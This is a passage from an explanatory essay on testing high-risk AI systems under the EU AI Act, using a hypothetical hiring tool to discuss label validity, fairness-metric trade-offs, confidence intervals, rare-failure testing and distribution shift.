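Article 10(2)(d) comes close to the idea of construct validity, though the Act doesn't use the term. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data governance to cover the assumptions a provider makes about what its data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that relies on old hiring decisions would have to write down that it assumes those decisions were right, and an assessor could then ask why it assumes this.

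The provider has at least two alternatives. It could use job performance, but it would know this only for applicants an employer hired. Or it could pay trained assessors to compare each application with the written requirements, without seeing the applicant's name or the original decision. The assessors' judgement matches the tool's stated task most closely, so I would choose it here despite the cost. Assessors also make mistakes and disagree, so the provider should have several of them label each application and record how often they differ.

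The provider can then check the labels themselves. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several components, summarised in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges. Content validity requires the labels to cover every relevant aspect of suitability, so labels that reflect years of experience but ignore language skills would fail. Convergent validity requires them to correlate with another measure of suitability, such as a structured interview, and predictive validity requires them to predict something relevant, such as job performance. Discriminant validity is in doubt if the labels change when the assessors see the same CV in a different layout, because the labels are then probably measuring presentation too. Validity comes in degrees, so none of these checks can prove the labels correct.

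### Choosing the test cases

The applications used for testing must also suit the intended purpose. Article 10(3) requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups the provider intends the system to be used on. Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used. For example, applications to software firms in Dublin would be poor evidence of how a tool meant for call centres in Lyon performs.

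A common method is stratified sampling, in which the developer keeps the proportions of certain characteristics the same in every subset of the data. This becomes difficult when several characteristics matter. Three languages, two sexes, two age bands, and the presence or absence of career breaks and foreign qualifications give 48 combinations. A test with 100 suitable applicants would have an average of about two per combination, far too few to measure recall in each.

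Developers often compromise by preserving the proportion of each characteristic separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can give poor estimates for people who combine several of them, so discrimination against, say, older women with foreign degrees could be missed. The provider has to decide which combinations matter most, and its risk analysis is a better guide to that than the data it already has. Article 10(3) allows it to meet the criteria through a combination of data sets, so it can collect extra applications from groups that are rare in its own records. It should then weight the results when calculating an overall figure.

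People who apply more than once create a less obvious problem. If someone applied for five jobs, and three of those applications are in the training data and two in the test data, the model may do well on those two because it was trained on nearly the same CV. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem with several photographs of one patient. Keeping all of a person's records in the same set gives a better estimate of performance on new people, though it makes stratification harder.

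### Why fairness metrics conflict

Once the provider has results for each group, it needs to decide what equal treatment means. It may want the same share of shortlisted people to be suitable in every group, which requires equal precision. It may also want suitable people to have the same chance of selection in every group, and unsuitable people likewise, which requires equal error rates. It usually can't achieve all of these at once.

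Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which examines COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were correct in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida.

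The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who are positive cases (reoffenders for COMPAS, suitable people for the hiring tool). PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. FNR is the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. Then:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting the cases in a group of *n* people. The group contains *pn* positive cases, and the tool finds *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. With precision PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*n* negative cases gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.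 In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

The same conflict appears in hiring. Say that 500 applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B, and that 80 of the first and 20 of the second are suitable:

| Version of the tool | Group | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 75% | 5% | 74% |
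| Equal error rates | B | 75% | 5% | 38% |
| Equal precision and recall | A | 75% | 4.8% | 75% |
| Equal precision and recall | B | 75% | 1.0% | 75% |

If the error rates are equal across groups, 24 of the 39 people the tool shortlists from group B are unsuitable, and recruiters may notice and start to discount everyone from that group. If precision is equal instead, an unsuitable person from group A is more than four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable person from group B. The tool can have both equal error rates and equal precision only if the base rates are equal or it makes no false positives.

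A false positive can bring a defendant a harsher penalty, but it gives a job applicant an undeserved interview. A false negative is the error that seriously harms the applicant, and both versions in the table keep recall equal. For this tool I would therefore require similar recall across groups first, and treat differences in precision and false positive rates as secondary, to be reported and reduced. The provider of a system that flags people for fraud investigation would have good reason to choose differently.

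Another option is to shortlist the same proportion of each group, which statisticians call statistical parity. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for it. The version with equal error rates doesn't achieve it, because it shortlists 16 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B. No metric in the test report can establish whether such a difference is unlawful, because that depends on anti-discrimination law.

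The base rates come from the labels. If past recruiters overlooked half of the suitable people in group B, the group would really have 40 suitable people instead of 20, and every figure for it would be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach note a similar problem in COMPAS, which counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is not the same as a crime. They describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. In their view, disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values, and we should have them openly instead of expressing them in mathematics that the people affected may not be able to follow.

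The Act requires at least some of this openness in the technical documentation. On the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(b) covers decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to comply, and point 4 requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. A provider that chooses equal recall over equal precision should explain that choice in that documentation.

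### Who sets the pass mark

The provider sets the threshold, although market surveillance authorities can later disagree. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

Human performance is an obvious starting point for setting a threshold. If experienced recruiters find 80 of the 100 suitable applicants in the same test, a tool that finds 55 looks inadequate. But recruiters vary, so the provider has to choose whether to compare the tool with the average recruiter or the best one. The threshold also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma detector should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements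 visits to a general practitioner.

There is a good argument for holding a hiring tool to a higher standard than an average recruiter. A candidate overlooked by one recruiter may have better luck elsewhere, but if ten employers use the same tool, it may reject that candidate ten times for the same bad reason.

On this basis, the provider might require the tool to find at least 85 percent of suitable applicants overall and at least 80 percent in each listed group, with a precision of at least 50 percent. The strict cutoff fails despite its 95 percent accuracy. The lenient cutoff passes overall, with a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 60 percent. But if 20 of the 100 suitable people had career breaks and the tool found only 15 of them, recall for that group would be 75 percent, and the lenient cutoff would fail too. The provider would have to improve the tool or change how it handles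 those applications. It should also have decided beforehand how much to allow for chance, since a result based on 20 people is very uncertain.

These numbers are defensible, but so are others. Estimates of relative harm vary widely even in fields where people have studied it for years. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. A consensus for hiring tools is therefore unlikely soon.

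A provider must define the pass mark before a test, but it can still choose a convenient one. It could run several rounds of tests during development, see that its tool finds about 70 percent of suitable applicants, and set the pass mark for the final round at 65 percent. The Act's wording probably doesn't forbid this, but the pass mark would then be based on the tool's performance rather than on applicants' needs. The best protection is to justify the figure at the start using the risk analysis and to explain any later change.

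### What the draft standards contribute

Providers had hoped that harmonised standards would answer some of these questions. The most relevant drafts are prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness.

CEN and CENELEC released the draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May 2026. Its free sample contains the scope, the table of contents and many of the definitions. According to the scope, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The table of contents lists separate processes for setting these criteria for residual risk (the risk left after all measures) and overall residual risk, a distinction that Article 9(5) also makes. It also lists annexes on interference with fundamental rights and on the objective evidence behind the criteria.

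The draft's chapter on testing defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives and of the means and schedule for achieving them. It requires a written plan in the risk management file. An assessor could compare that plan with the final report to see whether any planned metric was missing.

Some of the draft's definitions support a broad reading of "testing" in Article 9(6). Performance may include qualitative as well as quantitative findings, and a provider can test requirements documents and user guides as well as software. The draft also explains "state of the art" as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. Under that definition, a provider of a hiring tool wouldn't have to match the best result in the newest paper, but it would struggle to defend a method that the field had abandoned.

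The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, deals more directly with metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that it is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document, and that it was still being drafted in January 2026. In its non-binding guide on robustness, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, highlights the standard as an important technical reference.

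Expectations of this standard differ somewhat. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It still calls for clear, generally applicable requirements to ensure that those chosen are demonstrably appropriate, with explicit criteria for choosing between the options. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that European standards bodies typically avoid hard questions of value and that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect the standards to support procedural compliance and leave the main choices to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies.

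The scope of prEN 18228 suggests that the sceptics are right to doubt that standards will set numerical thresholds. A standard could still be useful by requiring the provider of a hiring tool to report recall, explain where its labels came from and justify its pass mark, without fixing that mark at 85 percent.

### Mapping the requirements to checks

Researchers have begun to translate the Act into concrete checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings and assigns verification methods to each. It distinguishes tests, which produce empirical evidence about a system's behaviour, from controls, which examine processes and documents. It also records whether each method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

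Only 13 of their 66 methods are tests. The other 53 are controls, such as checking that a person can override the system or that the provider has recorded where its data came from. A provider with excellent metrics may therefore have done only a small part of the work.

Several of the tests apply directly to the hiring tool. One checks the data for gaps in representation, and another checks calibration. If a tool gives confidence scores, about 80 percent of the applicants it rates as 80 percent likely to be suitable should be suitable. A third test verifies that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. The mapping also requires performance evidence that assessors can trace to the requirements, the risks and the intended purpose, as this section has done.

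Buscemi and colleagues are working with the truck maker Scania to apply their mapping to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicle networks. They present the mapping as a reusable reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and it doesn't specify which fairness metric to use when metrics conflict. An assessor could confirm that a provider had applied one of them but have no basis for saying it was the right one.

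### What the provider has to report

The results go into the technical documentation and the instructions for use. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the test data and testing procedures and include the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" is important, because a provider that lowered its pass mark after a disappointing round would have to keep the evidence. For the hiring tool, the central entry might read:

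> We tested the tool on 1,000 applications that we had not used in development. Three assessors labelled each one against the written job requirements. The tool found 90 of 100 suitable applicants (90 percent), above the pass mark of 85 percent. Of the 150 people it shortlisted, 90 were suitable (60 percent), above the pass mark of 50 percent. The tool failed the test because it found only 15 of 20 suitable applicants with career breaks (75 percent), below the pass mark of 80 percent. We chose recall, the share of suitable applicants the tool finds, as the main metric because a missed applicant loses the chance of a job, and recruiters may not correct the error.

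Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The European Commission's *Article 13* page shows that the instructions must also include the accuracy deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For example, if the tool is less accurate on scanned CVs, the employer should learn this from the instructions.

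The Act guarantees employers less information about group results than it guarantees authorities. Annex IV lists accuracy for specific groups as part of the technical documentation, but Article 13(3)(b) requires the instructions for use to include performance for such groups only "when appropriate". It is hard to see when this would be inappropriate for a hiring tool, but the provider makes that judgement first. If the instructions omit recall by group, an employer should ask for it before buying.

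## What a finite test sample can show

After setting its metrics and pass marks, a provider runs the system on a limited number of cases and draws a conclusion about all the cases the system will process in use. The conclusion holds only if the test cases are sampled independently from the same population as the cases in use, and the system doesn't change afterwards. For the hiring tool, this would mean a random sample of the applications employers will receive. The provider can't sample future applications, so it has to use recent ones and assume that later ones will resemble them.

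No formula can check this assumption. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making the evidence behind AI output visible, reports confidence intervals for its results but warns that they "do not establish representative sampling" or independence among related examples. If the conditions of use differ from those of the test, or the labels are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

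### From a score to an interval

With the strict cutoff, the hiring tool judged 950 of 1,000 applications correctly. Its observed accuracy is 95 percent. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right among all applications of this kind, is unknown. If the true accuracy is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* correct results in *n* cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

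A tool with a true accuracy of 94 percent could score 950 with a little luck, and one with 96 percent could do so with a little bad luck. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the observed result reasonably well. One good method is the Wilson score interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, uses for its error bars:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

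Here *p̂* is the observed share and *z* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). For 950 out of 1,000, the interval runs from 93.5 to 96.2 percent. If the provider repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. This doesn't mean the tool's accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying between 93.5 and 96.2 percent. To calculate that probability, the provider would also need to know how plausible each value was before the test.

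### Why small groups remain uncertain

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, and the tool judges 47 of them correctly. That is 94 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from 83.8 to 97.9 percent, so the tool could be wrong about anywhere from one in 50 of these applicants to one in six. The result is too imprecise to show that the tool works about as well for them as for everyone else.

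Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which works well enough for the full sample. For the group of 50, it gives an impossible upper limit of 100.6 percent. If the tool had judged all 50 cases correctly, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if 50 cases had proved the tool perfect, while the Wilson interval would extend down to 93 percent.

This problem is common. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) switched to Wilson intervals because some patient groups were small (one had 25 people) and some pass rates were close to 100 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small pass/fail samples and found that the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval performed best.

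A better formula can describe the uncertainty correctly but can't remove it. The width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a provider needs about four times as many cases to halve the width.

Measuring recall takes a larger sample than measuring accuracy, because only suitable applicants count towards it. With the lenient cutoff, the tool found 15 of the 20 suitable people with career breaks among the 1,000 applicants, or 75 percent, which is below its pass mark of 80 percent. The interval runs from 53 to 89 percent, which includes the pass mark. A tool with a true recall of exactly 80 percent would find 15 or fewer of the 20, and fail, in 37 percent of such tests. A tool with a true recall of 70 percent would find at least 16, and pass, in 24 percent of them.

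To estimate recall in this group to within about 5.5 percentage points, the provider would need roughly 200 suitable applicants with career breaks. If the proportions stayed the same, it would have to collect and label 10,000 applications to find them.

### Testing many groups at once

When providers test several groups, some may fail by chance. If a test covers ten groups of 50 people and requires 45 correct results in each, a tool whose true accuracy is 95 percent in every group has about a 4 percent chance of failing in any given group and a 32 percent chance of failing in at least one.

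The test can also miss poor performance. A system whose true accuracy for a group is only 85 percent would still pass this test for that group 22 percent of the time. If a provider calculates ten metrics and reports the best one, that result is partly due to luck.

The clinical study mentioned above made 30 comparisons and applied the Holm procedure, a statistical method for handling multiple comparisons, to groups of them. The procedure ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. In a group of ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its limit. This keeps the probability of even one false finding in the group below 5 percent.

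The correction suits a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a difference that isn't real. In a test for discrimination, however, it makes harm to a group harder to establish, and a provider could misuse it to explain away a bad result. If the provider instead has to show that every group reaches its pass mark, applicants don't need the correction to protect them. A tool that works badly for older applicants can pass only if the sample of older applicants happens to make it look better than it is, however many other groups the provider tests. The provider faces a greater risk that a good tool will fail. It can reduce that risk by planning larger samples from the start, or by planning a second sample for any group that fails and reporting both results.

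### Two readings of a 95 percent threshold

A provider that writes "accuracy of at least 95 percent" in its test plan has not fully defined its threshold. The provider might mean that the observed score must reach 95 percent, which takes 950 correct results out of 1,000. Or it might mean that the lower confidence bound must reach 95 percent, so that the test gives good evidence that the true accuracy is at least that high. With a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the lower side, the tool then needs 962 correct results.

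The difference is large:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing if the observed score must reach 95% | Chance of passing if the lower bound must reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
| 94% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 54% | 4% |
| 96% | 95% | 41% |
| 97% | Over 99% | 94% |

When only the observed score counts, a tool with a true accuracy of 94 percent passes about one time in ten. If the provider retests it on new applications after each failure, it has a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts. The provider of a slightly inadequate tool also benefits from a smaller test, because the same tool would pass 44 percent of the time with 100 cases instead of 1,000.

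Requiring the lower bound to reach 95 percent reverses this incentive. A tool with a true accuracy of 96 percent should pass, but it would fail a 1,000-case test more often than not. With 5,000 cases, it would pass about 96 percent of the time. The uncertainty counts against the provider, but the provider can reduce it by testing more cases.

"Probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8) fits either reading. The duty in Article 9(6) to *ensure* consistent performance favours the lower bound, since an observed score of exactly 95 percent leaves it almost an open question whether the true accuracy is that high. The draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, would be a suitable place to specify which reading applies.

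The choice would change the result for the hiring tool. With the lenient cutoff, the tool found 90 of 100 suitable applicants, above the pass mark of 85 percent. But the one-sided lower bound is about 84 percent, so the tool would narrowly fail on overall recall too if the lower bound had to meet the pass mark.

For very small groups, the lower bound is too demanding to be the only rule. With 20 suitable people and a pass mark of 80 percent, the tool would have to find all 20 to pass. With 13, even a perfect score would not be enough. A provider could reasonably apply the lower bound to its main metrics and to the groups most exposed according to its risk analysis, and collect enough cases for those. For the remaining groups, it could require the observed score to reach the pass mark and report the interval beside it. It should write this choice into the test plan before seeing any results.

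### When the cases are related

The calculations so far treat every application as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, a provider might get its 1,000 applications from ten employers, 100 from each. Applications to one employer share features such as the application form and the local labour market. If the tool misreads that form, it may make dozens of errors with the same cause.

Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give equally precise results, with this formula:

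effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of cases from each employer, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how much more alike results are within an employer than between employers. Even a ρ of 0.05 reduces the 1,000 applications to an effective sample of about 168 independent ones and widens the interval around 95 percent to between 90.6 and 97.4 percent. Taking 50 applications from each of 20 employers would raise the effective sample to about 290 while keeping the total at 1,000.

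A test at only one site is less informative than the formula suggests. Data on 1,000 patients from one hospital may give a good estimate of how a diagnostic system performs there. But without a second hospital for comparison, the provider can't estimate ρ or how much performance varies between hospitals. Running the system ten times on each patient's data wouldn't help, because this adds no new patients and only measures whether the system repeats its answers.

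*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the related case in which one failure changes the probability that the next run fails. Its method requires assessors to state how confident they are that runs depend on each other, positively or negatively, before they draw a conclusion from the test. A provider that leaves ρ out of its report still has this problem, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

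### No failures and the rule of three

A test without failures still leaves room for a considerable failure rate. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent cases. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

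For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If a system has no failures in 300 cases, the provider can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The approximation is less exact for very small samples, but the conclusion is the same. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* calculates, using the Wilson method, that no failures in 15 cases leaves an upper limit of about 20 percent on the failure rate.

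If the system fails once during the test, the provider needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 6,300 if it fails twice. Even a system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the claimed limit, has a 26 percent probability of failing at least once in a 3,000-case test.

For the hiring tool, a failure of this kind might be an error that makes it reject every application in a certain file format. Running the tests would take little time, but someone has to decide whether each result is right. If three assessors spend five minutes each on an application, 3,000 applications take 750 hours. Testing a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 years of work for one person.

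### Rare and severe failures

The required test sample becomes impractically large when a failure can kill someone and society therefore expects it to be extremely rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

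That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To show a death rate 20 percent below the human rate, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. More common events need far less driving. For reported crashes of any kind, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate.

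Experience since then fits this pattern. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company says this is still too few for a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. Its own data do show a clear difference for more frequent harms, with 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also found a lower crash rate, 1.28 against 4.06 per million miles, over about 50 million miles.

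Those 271 million miles come from a service already operating and cover several versions of the software, so there is less evidence about each version. The AI Act leaves most vehicle safety rules to separate legislation, but the same problem arises for any system whose failures are rare and deadly. Article 9(8) requires the provider to finish its tests before release, but evidence on this scale usually becomes available only afterwards.

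Two papers from 1993 had already reached a similar conclusion about software in general. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, covers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a typical requirement for aircraft. A tester running one copy of software with that failure rate would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

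Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. Some high-risk AI systems receive inputs this rarely, but testers still have to establish the correct answer for each case, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the software.

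Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian probability, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. If the observer has no useful prior beliefs and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failure is only 50 percent. For the same probability of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

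Fixing each fault as it appears can take more and more testing for each further gain in reliability. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, improving the average time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing, because the frequent faults appeared first and only the rare ones remained. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a provider that retrains its model after a failure can't simply add the old failure-free cases to the new ones.

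### What can supplement a larger sample

Providers have several ways to learn more from the cases they can afford, but each needs an assumption that the test itself doesn't verify.

Stratified sampling works well for small groups if the provider takes extra cases from them and weights the results by each group's share of real applicants. If the tool is 95 percent accurate for the 80 percent of applicants with conventional CVs and 85 percent accurate for the others, its overall accuracy is 93 percent, even if the provider tested equal numbers from each group. This weighting assumes the provider knows the shares and sampled fairly within each group. For an employer whose applicants are split equally between the two groups, overall accuracy would be 90 percent. Stratification helps with rare failures only if the provider knows which kinds of cases to sample for them.

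Targeted stress tests concentrate on difficult situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. They estimated that it crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and found previously unknown dangerous situations.

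Testers can expose a bad system quickly, but they would need a very long time to show that an excellent one is as safe as it seems. Passing a stress test doesn't establish a failure rate unless the tester knows how often the tested situations occur in use. Littlewood and Strigini go further and regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging. Engineers can overload a bridge to show that it will hold a normal load, but software often fails on an odd combination of inputs under a normal load.

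Simulation can supply millions of test cases at little expense, but they are informative only if the simulated world contains the things that cause failures, at realistic frequencies. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but these were crashes that human drivers had, and a computer may crash for different reasons. Similarly, if a provider tests a hiring tool on artificial CVs, they will include only the oddities the provider thought of.

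Prior evidence can reduce the required sample. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used a conservative Bayesian method to recalculate the RAND figure of 275 million miles without a death. The assessor states how confident they are, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the method takes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90 percent prior confidence, but rises to 476 million with 10 percent.

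The saving depends on whether the 90 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could justify it, if the subsystem doesn't use machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional means. A developer's good record provides weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no prior knowledge and sees *n* projects out of *n* succeed should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

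Evidence from an earlier version can also count, but with less weight. Suppose a car's first version has driven those 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99 percent sure it is no worse. If the assessor is 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops this approach for cars that move to a different environment, giving the old evidence partial weight instead of accepting or discarding all of it.

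Structured safety arguments, often called safety cases, combine these kinds of evidence. Waymo uses one to decide whether a version is ready for release, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that decision. A safety case states a main claim, such as "the risk is acceptable", along with the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each. A reader can then see which claims rest on test data and which on engineering judgement. The argument depends on its writers having thought of all the important hazards and on the pieces of evidence not sharing a hidden flaw. If developers built the simulator and chose the stress tests using the same mistaken assumptions about road traffic, good results in both are weaker evidence than they appear.

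Littlewood and Strigini found that developers mostly combined evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They thought that even a rigorous combination would raise confidence somewhat but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

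A provider's best response to a rare and severe failure is often to change the design so that safety depends less on a failure rate nobody can measure. For example, an AI component might stop a motorised toy before it injures a child. The provider can't run enough trials to show that the component fails less than once in ten million uses. But the provider can limit the motor's force mechanically, so that an AI failure no longer causes a serious injury, and engineers can test that limit with ordinary methods. Article 9 of the AI Act also puts design measures first.

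## When the conditions of use differ from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use. It can make a test score wrong by far more than the confidence interval indicates.

### How cases in use can differ

Let *x* be an input, such as a job application, and *y* the correct answer for it, "suitable" or "unsuitable". A test set contains different kinds of application in certain proportions, P(*x*), and each kind has some probability of coming from a suitable person, P(*y* | *x*).

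Sometimes the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A provider might test its hiring tool on typed CVs and then sell it to a call centre whose applicants send phone photos of theirs. Photographing a CV doesn't change how suitable the applicant is, but the tool may misread the photo.

The base rate can change too. With the lenient cutoff, the tool found 90 of 100 suitable applicants and wrongly shortlisted 60 of the 900 others. Suppose another employer gets 1,000 applicants, of whom only 20 are suitable. With the same error rates, the tool would shortlist 18 of the 20 and about 65 of the others. Recall would still be 90 percent, but precision would drop from 60 to 22 percent, below the pass mark of 50.

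In a third form, concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. A well-written covering letter in French used to be decent evidence that the applicant could write French, but it is much weaker evidence now that applicants can have a language model write it. The applications may look the same as before, but a tool that relies on the letter will make more mistakes.

A provider can adjust its scores for some of these changes. If it knows the new mix of applications, it can reweight its results, and if it knows the new base rate, it can recalculate precision as above. Both corrections assume the tool's error rates within each group stay the same. If the correct answers have changed, the provider needs new applications with new labels.

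A provider can infer little about performance in use from a test score unless it assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. Say a hiring tool is 95 percent accurate in the test, but a fifth of one employer's applicants are of a kind the test didn't include. If the tool stays 95 percent accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy there could be anywhere from 76 percent, if it gets all the unfamiliar applicants wrong, to 96 percent, if it gets them all right. To narrow that range, the provider has to assume that the unfamiliar applicants resemble the others or test the tool on some of them.

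### One sepsis model in many hospitals

American hospitals have produced unusually good evidence on how models perform at new sites. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. At that level, a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about four times in five.

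*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUROC of only 0.63 when tested on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when clinicians intervened. The researchers used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had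 acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the clinically meaningful one. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a problem of construct validity, and the study can't fully separate them.

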